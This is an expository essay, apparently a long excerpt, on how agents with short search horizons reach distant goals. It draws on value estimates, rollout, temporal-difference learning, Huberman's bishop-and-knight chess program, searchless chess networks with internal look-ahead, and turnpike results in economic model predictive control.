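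Square −2 violates the condition. Its score is 0.6, but the best option the agent can find from there is to stay for another step, which is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The same notes show that when an estimate violates the condition, the agent falls short of it by at most the discounted sum of the violations along its path. An agent that stays on square −2 incurs a violation of 0.06 at every step, for a discounted sum of 0.6. This lowers the guaranteed value from 0.6 to zero, and the agent does collect exactly zero.

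Control engineers call this a Lyapunov condition. Bertsekas uses it to guarantee stability, which here means that the total cost is finite from every starting point. Estimates can work without meeting the condition, as the machine's estimate with K = 1 does. On the row of squares, a score of zero for every square meets the condition but is useless, because it guarantees a total reward of only zero.

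Policy rollout, which scores a state by what an existing *base policy* would collect from there, automatically satisfies the condition. The search includes the base policy's next action among its options, so the best option is worth at least as much as following the base policy. Rollout therefore does no worse than its base policy. With several base policies, an agent that scores each state by whichever policy would collect the most from there does at least as well as every one of them.

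The improvement can be very large. Suppose the base policy on the row of squares picks one of the three moves at random at each step. From square 0 it collects 0.0037 on average, because it usually takes so long to reach the goal that discounting removes most of the reward. But its average is higher the closer it starts to the goal, so these averages rank the squares in the right order. An agent that searches one step and scores each square by the base policy's average from there goes straight to the goal and collects 0.387, about a hundred times as much. Neither the agent nor the base policy has been trained or has a plan for reaching square 10.

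In practice, the agent has to estimate those averages by simulation, and far from the goal they differ little between neighbouring squares. The notes recommend comparing actions under the same random draws, which makes the estimated differences more accurate. Programs also save time by stopping each simulation early and scoring the position it has reached. According to the notes, this sometimes gives better decisions than simulating to the end.

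### Where estimates come from

Bertsekas's 2019 textbook separates estimates that a program computes before it starts to act from those it computes while acting. Estimates computed in advance make each decision fast, while those computed during the task suit problems whose details change or become known only at the last moment. When an estimate is computed also affects how reliable it is for a position that the agent has never visited.

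The oldest method is to write the estimate by hand. A programmer chooses *features* of a position, such as the balance of material on a chessboard or the number of moves available, and gives each a weight. Scoring a new position this way assumes that positions with the same features are worth the same. If the feature is distance from square 10, this works for every square in the row, visited or not. It fails when the list leaves out something that matters, because the program gives the same score to any two positions whose listed features match.

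A related method solves a simpler problem exactly and uses the answer as the score. The simpler problem may leave out chance events or some of the constraints, or it may group many states into one. This gives a score for every position in the simpler problem, but the score is wrong wherever the omitted details decide the outcome.

Rollout can score any position the model can represent, even one the agent has never visited, because the simulation can start there. The score is only as good as the model, and it measures what the base policy would achieve from that position. If the base policy cannot exploit a strong position, rollout will rate it as weak.

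The remaining source is experience. In *temporal-difference learning*, which Reiter and colleagues describe, the agent compares the score of a state with the reward it then received plus the discounted score of the next state. It moves the first score part of the way towards the second figure:

E(s) ← E(s) + α { r + γE(s′) − E(s) }

Here α is the learning rate. Suppose all scores on the row start at zero, α is 0.5 and the agent happens to walk from square 0 to the goal. The first trip changes only the score of square 9, which rises to 0.5. On the second trip, square 8 rises to 0.225 and square 9 to 0.75. The effect of the reward moves back one square per trip, so the score of square 0 stays at zero until the tenth. By then the agent can follow the rising scores from the start to the goal, although each update used information from only one step ahead.

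Learning of this kind corrects some errors but not others. If the agent keeps learning while it sits on square −2, the score there falls by 5 per cent at every step, and a two-step agent leaves after nine steps and finds the goal. Overestimates attract the agent, and its visits correct them unless the position is a dead end, but underestimates keep the agent away, so it may never correct them.

A neural network has a further problem, because it scores every position, including those unlike anything in its training. In *Planning with a Receding Horizon for Manipulation in Clutter*, Bejjani, Papallas and colleagues (2018) trained a network on successful plans, which contained no information about the actions the planner had not chosen. The network's scores for those actions could be arbitrary, and sometimes higher than the score of the correct action. Therefore, if an unchosen action scored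 at least as well as the chosen one during training, the researchers reset its score as though it left the robot four steps further from the goal. They justified the figure on the grounds that a mistake in pushing objects can usually be corrected with a few extra actions.

### Experiments with learned estimates

The robot in that study had to push one of three boxes into a target area on a crowded surface and leave the other two roughly where they were. A conventional planner took 20 to 30 actions to do this. Bejjani and colleagues trained the network on thousands of the planner's complete solutions, then improved it with reinforcement learning. They tested the network on 500 simulated tasks, using no search, a three-step search and a six-step search.

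| Search | Success with values learned from plans | Success after reinforcement learning | Seconds per successful task (after reinforcement learning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 52% | 0.6 |
| Three steps, three simulated sequences | 78% | 89% | 8 |
| Six steps, six simulated sequences | 88% | 94% | 21 |

A search that covered a small part of the task raised the success rate from about half to about nine-tenths. The effect of the horizon is uncertain, because agents with longer horizons also simulated more sequences. The six-step agent simulated 36 actions before each move, and the three-step agent simulated nine.

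Better training could also replace some of the search. With the improved network, the three-step agent did about as well as the six-step agent with the original network, in less than half the time. Without search, however, the same improvement added less than four percentage points.

The conventional planner solved 98 per cent of the tasks when the simulated physics matched its model exactly. When the researchers made small random changes to the shape, friction and density of the boxes, the success rate of its fixed plans fell to about 25 per cent. The six-step agent still succeeded 94 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent with changes three times as large. In three trials on a real robot arm, it succeeded every time, while the fixed plans failed twice.

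The best length for a search may vary from one moment to the next. In *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning*, Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel (2019) trained several value networks and used their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. The agent searched to its full horizon when the networks disagreed and could search less when they agreed. *Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead* (2022) also varies search depth, and demonstrates the method in a maze and on Atari video games. Bertsekas suggests spending extra effort on promising positions where the next decision is critical or irreversible, if the program can recognise them.

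Lu and colleagues tested their agent on simulated robots that were never put back on their feet after a fall. In one task, a hopping robot had to match a target speed that changed without warning. A planner with no value estimate followed the target closely but sometimes fell over, because its search did not account for the later consequences of falling. Its average reward per step was −0.30, while two planners that used learned values scored about 0.5. A trained policy without any search did worst of the three approaches, because it fell over trying to reach a new speed and struggled to recover.

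The advantage of learned values depended on the task. When the target speed stayed the same, the planner without a value estimate scored 0.36 and the adaptive agent only 0.12. On a simulated humanoid, the planner without an estimate did as well as any of the others. The estimate adds little when the search is long enough to reveal the important consequences.

The hopping task also exposed a weakness in using disagreement between networks to measure uncertainty. After a change in the world, the networks' predictions could still match, because they had all been trained on the same outdated experience. Lu and colleagues therefore added a second test, which detected the change by comparing the predicted values with the rewards that the planner found in its search.

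### Estimates learned under old conditions

People may have the same difficulty when economic policy changes. The economist Michael Woodford modeled this in *Monetary Policy Analysis When Planning Horizons Are Finite* (2018), using a design taken from chess and Go programs. Households and firms in the model plan only a limited time ahead, then score the situation at the end of the plan with a value function learned from experience.

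Standard models assume that people work out the consequences of a central bank's announcement for the entire future. In some of these models, a promise to hold interest rates low for a very long time leads to lower inflation, a prediction economists call neo-Fisherian. In Woodford's model, households can respond to the part of the promise that falls within their planning horizon. They judge anything later using values they learned under the old policy and revise only gradually. Woodford finds that this model sometimes behaves much like the standard one and sometimes very differently, and that the neo-Fisherian prediction relies on assuming full foresight where that assumption is unreliable.

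On the row of squares, the equivalent would be to move the reward from square 10 to square −10 without telling the agent. The agent would keep going right, following scores that used to be exactly correct, until new experience changed them.

### Has long-range planning moved into training?

An agent that can act well with a short search because of what it learned earlier may still plan far ahead, but during training. The best early evidence for this view is OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. It made about 20,000 decisions in a game of about 45 minutes, without searching ahead. A neural network chose each action directly from the current observation and its memory of the game so far.

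In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner and colleagues (2019) tested how much the discount factor γ used in training affected their program's play. They defined the reward horizon as the game time per decision divided by 1 − γ. Starting from a skilled version trained with a three-minute horizon, they continued its training with various horizons. Longer horizons produced stronger play, up to the longest they tried, which were between six and twelve minutes. The program did no search at any point, and its play improved because training gave more weight to distant rewards.

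The engineers supplied part of that long-range knowledge by also rewarding intermediate achievements, such as collecting gold, so the network did not have to learn on its own that these help win a game many minutes later.

Bertsekas concludes that search during play does most to determine the quality of the moves, and that training is secondary. AlphaZero plays much better when it searches than when it relies on its network alone, and TD-Gammon plays much better with rollout than without it. The robot experiment supports this conclusion for its own task, since the network failed about half the time without a search. OpenAI Five and later chess networks are clear counterexamples because they play strongly without searching. Reiter and colleagues find that the balance depends on the application. Engineers tend to use model predictive control where data are scarce and a good model is available,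 and reinforcement learning where they can generate large amounts of training data.

Even when the value estimate comes mostly from training, that training need not involve planning. Bejjani and colleagues trained their network on complete plans, each made by a planner that searched all the way to the goal. But temporal-difference learning builds up an estimate from one-step comparisons, and the agent never has a plan that runs from start to finish. The random-walk example needs no training. A good estimate must reflect distant consequences, but it can do so through many short updates, simulations of a poor policy, or a programmer's choice of features.

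The claim is therefore too strong in general, but it does show where a limit on foresight would have to apply. OpenAI Five did not search, so limiting its search depth would have changed nothing. Training it with a shorter reward horizon, a restriction that researchers have since tried with language models, would have made it a weaker player.

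## Chess: reaching a distant win by short searches

A king, bishop and knight can force checkmate against a lone king from almost any position, but the win can take 33 moves. Barbara Huberman's Stanford doctoral thesis, *A Program to Play Chess End Games* (1968), describes a program that wins this ending with searches that look at most seven of its own moves ahead. Huberman also gave an informal proof that the program always reaches checkmate. The proof sets out conditions under which an agent is certain to reach a goal far beyond the range of its searches.

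### Two tests and a short search

The program plays White, which has the extra pieces, and a person plays the black king. The program's chess knowledge is in two tests, which Huberman called *better* and *worse*. Both compare a position that White could reach with the position where the search began. *Better* detects progress, while *worse* detects disasters, such as the loss of a piece, and saves time by ruling out moves that are unlikely to help.

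The program then works as follows:

1. Generate every position that White can reach in one move, and discard those that are worse.
2. If one of the others is better, play that move at once.
3. If not, examine every Black reply and every White answer to it, and compare the results with the starting position.
4. Accept a first move if White can reach a better position whatever Black replies. Reject it if some reply leaves White with only worse positions.
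5. If no move is acceptable yet, search one White move deeper.
6. Play the accepted move and the prepared answers to Black's replies until the better position is on the board. Then discard the search and start again.

Huberman counts depth in White moves, so a search of depth n covers 2n − 1 *half-moves*, or single moves by either side. Each search goes only as far as the nearest improvement and produces a small policy with an answer to every Black reply. The program follows that policy to its end before it searches again.

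The ending with king and rook against king is a simple example. A rook controls the row and column it stands on, so it can fence the black king into a rectangle. The program tries to reduce the number of squares in the rectangle. When only two squares are left, it switches to a different method to deliver checkmate. When a smaller rectangle was the only sign of progress, some searches had to go eight White moves deep. Huberman then also counted moving the white king closer to the rook as progress, and the maximum depth in this phase fell to four.

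### The bishop and knight ending

Winning with a bishop and knight is much harder. White can force checkmate only in or next to a corner of the bishop's colour, so Black heads for a corner of the other colour. White has to drive Black's king to the edge of the board and then along the edge to a corner of the bishop's colour.

Huberman sorted the positions of this ending into eight numbered stages. Positions in higher stages are better, and some stages also have a scale of progress within them.

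| Stage | Position | Progress within the stage | Usual search, in White moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stalemate, or Black can win a piece within two moves | None | Rejected |
| 1 | Knight in a corner, or white king too far away to protect the bishop | None | Short |
| 2 | Anything that fits no other stage | White king closer to the centre | Up to 2 on the way to the centre |
| 3 | Black king behind the bishop's diagonal | Smaller area, better-placed knight and king | Up to 6 |
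| 4 | Black king stuck on the edge | None | 2 |
| 5 | Black king on its way along the edge | Black king closer to the mating corner | Very short, with one exception of 7 |
| 6 | Black king stuck near the mating corner | None | A few moves |
| 7 | Checkmate | None | None |

In one of Huberman's sample games, the white king began three squares from the centre and reached it on move 3. A search then found moves 4 to 6, which put the black king behind the bishop's diagonal. By move 10 White had reduced the black king's area, and by about move 20 the black king was stuck on the edge, near the wrong corner. The deepest search of the game produced moves 25 to 31, which dealt with Black's attempt to break away from the edge. Checkmate came at about move 40, and the search that found it began only about four moves earlier.

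Huberman chose Black's moves to cause as much trouble as possible. The program wasted about four moves because it takes the first better position it finds rather than looking for the best one. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so a slow method can turn a win into a draw. Based on her sample games, Huberman expected the program to finish within that limit from any starting position.

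### Why the program reaches checkmate

The stages and the scales within them form a single ladder. Let L(x) be the level of position x on the ladder, a whole number from 0 to K. Level 0 contains the disasters, and level K is checkmate. The proof rests on three conditions:

- From every position that White can win, the program's search finds a way to force a higher level.
- Black's next move cannot lower the level.
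- White never accepts a stalemate or any other position from which it can no longer win.

Suppose the program searches from position p and forces position q. By the first condition, L(q) is at least L(p) + 1. Black then moves to some position p′, and by the second condition L(p′) is at least L(q). The level therefore rises by at least one with every search, so after n searches it is at least

L(p) + n

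The level cannot go above K, so the program needs fewer than K searches. The process can stop only when Black has no legal move, which means checkmate or stalemate, and the third condition rules out stalemate.

An ordering of this kind is a *progress measure*. It only has to rank some position within reach above the current one, with a gain that Black's reply can't undo. It need not show how good a position is or how many moves remain.

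Exact values for every position would not be enough to guide a short search to a win. A win in chess counts the same whenever it comes, so nothing is discounted and every winning position has the same value. A program using only these values could shuffle its pieces until the fifty-move rule produced a draw, unless its scores also took the move count into account. In the row of squares, the agent could use the exact values to choose a direction because discounting made closer squares worth more.

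Huberman's argument shows that checkmate will come, but not that it will come within fifty moves. The third stage alone has nine levels, and each search can run to six moves, so the argument would allow 54 moves there. The proof is also informal, as Huberman worked through one stage of the rook ending in detail and sketched the rest. In the bishop and knight ending, one practical rule accepts a position if it stops the black king from leaving its area, even if nothing else has improved. Huberman added a check to prevent one kind of repetition, but the proof doesn't cover the rule itself.

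### When the next improvement is too far away

The first condition links search length to the spacing of the levels. Huberman had to add levels to the third stage of the bishop and knight ending until the program could complete the searches.

| What counts as better in the third stage | Moves the search may need |
|---|---|
| Only reaching a later stage | More than 20 |
| Also a smaller area | More than 10 |
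| Also a better-placed knight and king | 6 in almost all cases, but 8 in one example |
| Also blocking an escape | 6 |

If the program counted only checkmate as an improvement, it would always play the best move. But in the hardest positions it would have to search 33 White moves (65 half-moves) deep, compared with 13 half-moves for the seven-move search.

A program that looked only one move ahead and required every move to improve the position would get stuck, because White sometimes has to let the area grow from size five to size six before shrinking it. During the seven-move search on the edge, White passes through positions in the second stage, although the search starts and ends in the fifth. The program allows such temporary setbacks because it compares only the final position with the starting one.

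In the rook ending, a limit on search depth could make an agent repeatedly gain and lose the same advantage. Suppose White cuts the rectangle from 20 squares to 16, but the white king is too far away to protect the rook. Black attacks the rook, and White has to move it. In Huberman's example, the smallest rectangle White can then keep has 20 squares again. Huberman's program would have to search deeper for a real improvement, and a program that couldn't might accept the 20 squares, cut them to 16 and lose the gain again. Huberman avoided the problem by counting a rectangle only if the white king was close enough to protect the rook.

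### Gains that the opponent can undo

The second condition is easy to break by accident. Chess books advise White to keep the two kings on the same file while the black king is on the edge. Huberman considered a test that would count this pattern as a separate stage. White could then reach the stage by lining up the kings, but Black could undo this by moving his king to the next file. The program would drop to a lower stage, line up the kings again and count the same progress twice.

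The program could not detect the repetition because it keeps no record of earlier positions after a search ends. Huberman solved this by defining the pattern more loosely when it is White's turn. The kings then only have to stand on the same file or neighbouring files, so Black's sidestep no longer takes the program out of the stage.

Most of Huberman's tests avoid the problem because they depend mainly on where White's pieces stand, and Black cannot move them. This dependence also limits the method, because a lone king can do little to disrupt White's arrangement, but an opponent with other pieces could attack it. Huberman thought the method could cover more endings, including queen against rook, if the program also evaluated positions after Black's moves.

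### Disasters just past the horizon

The third condition matters because the program moves to a better position without examining what Black can do next, so *worse* has to recognise danger from the arrangement of the pieces. In the bishop and knight ending, the black king can sometimes step between the two pieces and attack both, and White can save only one. White cannot force checkmate with only a bishop or a knight left. Huberman therefore placed positions that allow this attack in stage 0, even though Black needs two moves to capture a piece.

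A program without this kind of warning can suffer from the *horizon effect*. It may choose a move that leads to a loss it would have seen by searching one move deeper. It may also make pointless delaying moves that push an unavoidable loss beyond its search depth.

*Static Recognition of Potential Wins in KNNKB and KNNKN* (Heinz, 2004) describes two fast test games played by an early version of Heinz's chess program, DarkThought. The title refers to endings in which a king and two knights face a king and bishop (KNNKB) or a king and knight (KNNKN). Two knights cannot force checkmate against a lone king, and most players assume that they cannot do so in these endings either. In 1995 DarkThought scored nearly all such positions as draws. In both games it steered into one of these endings when its opponent could force checkmate, in two moves in one game and three in the other. It detected the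 loss only after reaching the position. In one of the games, a different queen move would have secured a draw.

The scoring rule was right for the great majority of positions. But an extra piece can harm the defender, because it prevents stalemate and may block the defending king's escape. Two knights have 300 to 600 winning positions against a lone king, all of them checkmate in one, but 160,000 to 320,000 against a king and knight. The rare errors mattered because the program's own choices led to the wrongly scored positions, as with the single wrong score on the row of squares.

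Searching a little further would not reliably have helped. The three-move checkmate takes five half-moves, and the first four are quiet. Chess programs usually search beyond their normal limit only for captures and checks, so they can miss a quiet sequence near the end of a search. Heinz instead wrote rules that recognise the dangerous patterns. Like Huberman's stage 0, these rules account for the danger in the position's score, so the program doesn't have to search far enough to see what the patterns lead to.

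### Who planned the route?

One could argue that Huberman's program had a long plan, because its stages outlined one. The outline came largely from textbooks by the chess masters José Capablanca and Reuben Fine. The books gave only a limited example for the third stage, so Huberman had to invent most of the method for it.

People supplied the long-range knowledge but not a sequence of moves, and the program never worked one out. It identifies the stage from the board each time, so it can start anywhere on the ladder. The ladder is therefore part of a policy, which is much more robust than a fixed forty-move plan against an opponent who can choose every reply.

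Some of this knowledge can also come from short searches. In an experiment with the rook ending, Huberman had the program record which features distinguished successful moves from unsuccessful ones. She then gave it more than fifty positions that would normally require a search. It moved immediately in 16 of them, including seven of the last ten. It learned, for example, to move the white king onto the boundary of the rectangle, which prepares for a smaller rectangle. Huberman still supplied the stages and the list of features.

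No one has a proven ladder for the whole game of chess, so programs that play full games rely on numerical estimates, which can be wrong. They usually combine these estimates with search, as AlphaZero does, though some recent networks play without search.

### Networks that play without search

In 2024 Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to imitate the scores that Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, gives to moves. The network scores the position after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the best score. This is a one-step search with a learned value estimate. The program's rating was 2895 against people in online blitz games and 2299 in a tournament against chess engines. Ratings are relative to the pool of opponents, so the two figures are not on the same scale.

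In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) cite the gap as a reason for caution. They describe the best searchless networks as master-level and think the evidence doesn't support "grandmaster". Online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings, and nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls of serious tournaments.

The starting point is Chessformer, a network from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero. It chooses a move in a single pass, without scoring the resulting positions one by one, and is rated about 2374. It learned from games that an engine had played with a full tree search, and was trained to match how often the search had visited each move. Its judgement therefore comes from a very large number of searches, although it does no searching when it plays.

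Miłosz and colleagues tested Chessformer on positions with a forced checkmate and counted a position as solved only if every move kept the checkmate on course. Its accuracy fell as the winning sequence got longer, partly because more moves had to be right. Dividing each success rate by the one for the next shorter checkmate gives a rough estimate of accuracy on the first move alone, provided that the positions along the way are about as hard as those in the tests.

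| Forced checkmate in | Solved | Rough accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% | 75% |

On this estimate, even the first move is harder to find when the checkmate is further away. Judgement without search is weakest when the result depends on one exact sequence of moves.

Training the network on such sequences could strengthen that judgement. Miłosz and colleagues did this as a control experiment, using puzzles that were not in their tests. Accuracy on 100,000 test puzzles rose from 93.85 to 96.80 per cent, and on the hardest group from 60 to 68 per cent. But the network's rating fell by 258 points. In 1,000 games against the original version, the retrained network won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

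The result was even more extreme for a network trained by self-play with a strong bonus for spreading probability over many moves. It still solved 83 per cent of a set of 10,000 puzzles, but it lost 933 of 1,000 games to the original.

Miłosz and colleagues attribute the puzzle-trained network's decline to the positions it learned from. Every puzzle starts with a winning move available, but most positions in a game have none, and a player must choose sensible moves there to create chances and avoid giving them away. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because the puzzle-trained network also learned from supplied solutions, while the self-play networks learned from predicted results. In any case, a player can be good at exploiting strong positions without being good at reaching them.

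Self-play with better safeguards had small effects. The best versions gained about 17 rating points and about one percentage point in puzzle accuracy.

### Look-ahead inside a network

A program without a search procedure may still look ahead, because its network could do so within a single pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for signs of this in an earlier Leela network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network has 15 layers and keeps separate internal numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it computes about a particular square.

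The study used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. It focused on the player's second move in each puzzle, which is the third half-move, played after the opponent's reply, and found three kinds of evidence.

First, they altered the board slightly to change the correct move, then copied the internal numbers for a single square from the altered position into the original. In layer 10, copying the square where the piece would land on the third half-move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Copying the most influential of the 61 ordinary squares reduced the log odds by only 0.55.

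Second, they found a component that often carries information from the landing square of the third half-move to that of the first. Setting just one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the component's other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect.

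Third, they trained a simple program, called a probe, to read the landing square of the third half-move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92 per cent of the time. The same method was right 15 per cent of the time with a network whose numbers were random, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

The first two experiments matter because a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Together they make a strong case that the network looks ahead in these puzzles. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead, and they studied only one line of play in each. They do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

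Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to the fifth and seventh half-moves. The probe became less accurate with distance. At the seventh half-move, which is the player's own fourth move, its accuracy was low but still better than with a random network. Cruz thinks this distance is close to the network's limit. The size of the effects varied greatly with the pattern of moves in the puzzle. In a separate set of 609 puzzles, Cruz found signs that the network considers more than one line, since disturbing the squares used by one line often made the network choose the other.

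A network can also find a winning move and not play it. According to Miłosz and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues showed in 2025 that a smaller Leela network often identifies the winning move in its middle layers, but that its last layer favours a safer one. When Sandmann and colleagues intervened to reduce this bias, the network played the winning move in most of these cases. The errors of the larger Chessformer network fit this account, since the correct move was its second choice in 71 per cent of the positions it got wrong.

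### How far judgement alone can go

In a small enough ending, judgement alone is enough. An endgame database stores the exact distance to the win for every position, so a program that consults it only has to choose the move with the shortest distance. Huberman's tests were much cruder, and her program made up for this by searching up to seven moves ahead.

Neural networks can play full games of chess at master level without an explicit search. This does not show that judging the current position alone is enough, because at least some of these networks look ahead internally when the tactics are difficult. The experiments concentrated on hard puzzles, so it is unknown how much of the networks' strength depends on this lookahead.

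Because a network can look ahead internally, the number of steps in a program's search procedure is only a lower limit on how far ahead it looks, and such a network still looks ahead without the procedure. But Jenner et al. and Cruz found look-ahead covering at most four of the player's own moves, and it was faint by the fourth. A game often lasts forty moves or more, so these networks, like Huberman's program, reach winning positions far beyond any line they could have examined at the start.

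## Accumulating resources through plans that are never finished

Huberman's chess program finishes each prepared sequence before it searches again. Replanning after every step, by contrast, can make an agent very strong but also prevent it from ever using its strength, because the agent may never carry out an action that all its plans leave until last.

### A stock that doubles

Suppose an agent owns a stock of a resource. At each step it either invests the whole stock, which doubles it, or consumes it all, which gives a reward equal to the stock and ends growth permanently. The agent searches three steps ahead and assigns no value to stock remaining at the end of the search. Its discount factor γ is above 1/2.

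If the stock is K, the possible plans have these scores:

- consume at once: K
- invest, then consume: 2γK
- invest, invest, then consume: 4γ²K
- invest three times: 0

Since 2γ is greater than 1, each delay raises the score, and the best plan is to invest twice and then consume. The agent invests once and searches again. All the scores have doubled, so the same plan is still best, and consumption is still two steps away. After 20 steps the agent holds 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 times its starting stock and has consumed nothing.

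The agent never planned for more than a fourfold gain. Its search first found a stock of that size after 18 steps, when the agent already held a quarter of it. An agent can therefore reach a position far stronger than any in its early plans, even without a value estimate. However, this agent's total reward so far is zero, less than it would have collected by consuming its stock at the start.

The table shows how the outcome changes if one feature of the example changes. The discount factor is 0.9 except where stated.

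| Change | What the agent does | Amount consumed, as a multiple of the starting stock |
|---|---|---|
| None | Invests forever | 0 |
| One-step horizon | Consumes at once | 1 |
| Any fixed horizon of two steps or more | Invests forever | 0 |
| Discount factor below 1/2 | Consumes at once | 1 |
| Agent completes each plan before replanning | Invests twice, then consumes | 4 |
| Known deadline after 20 steps | Invests 19 times, then consumes | 524,288 |
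| Growth stops at 1,024 times the starting stock | Invests ten times, then consumes | 1,024 |
| Terminal value for leftover stock | Invests forever | 0 |

A deadline helps by making the three-step agent do exactly what a planner with a 20-step search would do. The agent can learn of the deadline as late as just before its final move, because investing is the right choice at every earlier step. Lengthening the search instead would only postpone the planned consumption.

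A limit on growth keeps the agent from postponing consumption indefinitely, because the agent discounts future rewards. Once the stock stops growing, each step of waiting reduces the value of consuming it by a tenth, so the agent consumes it immediately.

A terminal value cannot stop the accumulation if it depends only on the stock left at the end. Every plan that includes consumption ends with no stock, so the terminal value adds the same amount to each, and investing twice before consuming is still the best of these plans. The only other plan, investing three times, also starts with investing. A terminal value can also cause accumulation that discounting would have prevented. With a discount factor of 0.4, the agent normally consumes at once. If it values each leftover unit at 2, investing three times scores 8 × 0.4³ × 2 = 1.024 times the stock, slightly more than consuming at once does,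 so the agent invests forever.

The agent also consumes nothing because its choice is all or nothing. In a variant, it can consume any share of its stock and invest the rest, and its reward is the logarithm of the amount consumed, so each doubling of consumption adds the same reward. With γ at 0.9, a three-step agent consumes 37 per cent of its stock at each step, and the stock grows by 26 per cent. A two-step agent consumes 53 per cent, and its stock shrinks by 5 per cent per step. An agent with an unlimited horizon would consume 10 per cent, and its stock would grow by 80 per cent. A longer search therefore leaves the agent with more stock, and every agent consumes something at each step.

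### Turnpikes

Postponing the last part of a plan is useful if that part does damage. Suppose a working machine earns 10 per step. Its owner can service it for 3, which leaves 7 and keeps it working. Skipping the service earns the full 10 but leaves the machine broken from the next step on.

The best plan of any fixed length is to service the machine at every step but the last and then wreck it, because losses after the plan ends don't count. An owner who looks at least two steps ahead and replans after each step never reaches the last step of a plan. The owner therefore always services the machine and earns 7 per step, which is the best possible average.

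The steady state in which the machine runs and gets regular service is a simple *turnpike*, a state or growth path near which optimal plans of very different lengths spend most of their time. Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, trace the name to the economist Paul Samuelson and his co-authors, who were studying how an economy should accumulate capital. They compared the path of fastest balanced growth to a toll motorway with a network of minor roads beside it. A driver may do best to stay on the minor roads for a short trip, but joining the motorway is always better for a long one, even if this adds some distance at both ends.

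Trélat and Zuazua prove an exact version for linear systems with quadratic costs. Let x(t) be the state at time t on the best route of total length T from x₀ to x₁, and let x̄ be the best steady state. For sufficiently long routes,

‖x(t) − x̄‖ ≤ C (‖x₀ − x̄‖ + ‖x₁ − x̄‖)(e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t)))

where the bars measure distance and the positive constants C and ν do not depend on T or the two endpoints. The first exponential fades as the route leaves its starting point, and the second grows as it nears its end. If ν is 1 and the route takes 20 units of time, the last bracket is about 0.00009 at the halfway point. The route has a short approach, a long middle section close to x̄ and a short exit. Making it longer extends mainly the middle section. For nonlinear systems, Trélat and Zuazua give a version that holds locally.

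An agent that keeps replanning can stay near the turnpike because the exit at the end of each plan takes about the same time however long the plan is. If the plan is much longer than the exit, its first step comes before the exit begins. The agent takes that step and replans, which moves the exit one step further into the future.

The search must also be long enough to make joining the turnpike worthwhile. Suppose the machine starts out broken, and repairing it takes one step and costs 12. An owner who looks two steps ahead expects to pay 12 and earn 10, and so never repairs the machine. With three steps, the expected total is −12 + 7 + 10 = 5, so the owner repairs it and earns 7 per step in the long run instead of 0.

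### When replanning is close to optimal

Control engineers study such problems under the name *economic model predictive control*. The controller directly minimises energy use or maximises output, for example, without being told which steady state to aim for. Engineers often leave out any special score or constraint for the end of each plan. In *Robust Economic Model Predictive Control without Terminal Conditions*, Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues (2019) credit Grüne and Stieler with explaining why this often works, and extend the explanation to systems with bounded disturbances.

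The main condition is *strict dissipativity*. In terms of rewards, it requires a bounded function S, which assigns a stored value to each state, such that every available action satisfies

r(s, a) − r* ≤ S(s) − S(s′) − α(d)

Here r* is the reward per step in the best steady state, s′ is the next state, and d is the distance of the current state and action from that steady state. The penalty α(d) is zero at the steady state and grows with distance. The inequality means that the agent can earn more than r* only by using up something it has stored, and that it loses some of the stored value whenever it is away from the steady state.

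The machine satisfies this condition if a working machine has a stored value of 10, a broken one has a stored value of 0, and the penalty for leaving the steady state is 7. Skipping a service earns 3 more than the steady 7, and the right-hand side is also 3 (10 − 0 − 7). The inequality also holds when a broken machine is left idle or repaired.

The doubling example cannot satisfy this condition. Its only steady state is an empty stock, where the reward is zero. Investing a stock of K turns it into 2K and also gives zero reward, so the stored value of 2K must be no higher than that of K. Consuming a stock gives a reward equal to its size, so the stored value of any stock must exceed that of an empty one by at least that size. Since K can grow into 2K, 4K, 8K and so on, its stored value would have to be larger than any finite number.

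The agent must also be able to reach the best steady state from its starting point at a cost that doesn't grow with the length of the plan. Near that steady state, it must be able to steer from any state to any other in a fixed number of steps.

Dissipativity and the first of these conditions are enough to produce a turnpike. Adding up the inequality over a plan of H steps gives

total reward − Hr* ≤ S(start) − S(end) − sum of the penalties

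Since the agent can reach the steady state while losing only a limited amount of reward, the best plan earns at least Hr* − C for some constant C. Its penalties therefore add up to at most C plus the largest possible fall in stored value, however long the plan is, so it can spend only a limited number of steps far from the steady state. For an owner who starts with a working machine, C is zero and the stored value can fall by at most 10. Each step away from the steady state adds a penalty of 7, so the owner's plans can contain at most one such step, and they do contain one.

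With the steering condition as well, Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues obtain a performance bound of the form

long-run average reward ≥ r* − ε(H)

where the error ε(H) shrinks to zero as the search horizon H grows. The bound applies once H is long enough. An agent whose every plan ends badly can therefore come as close as its designer likes to the performance of the best steady state.

For linear systems with quadratic costs, Breiten and Pfeiffer (2018) prove in *On the turnpike property and the receding-horizon method for linear-quadratic optimal control* that the gap between the replanner's path and the best one shrinks exponentially as the search gets longer. Their controller scores the end of each search with an estimate derived from the best steady state, which roughly approximates the true value of nearby states.

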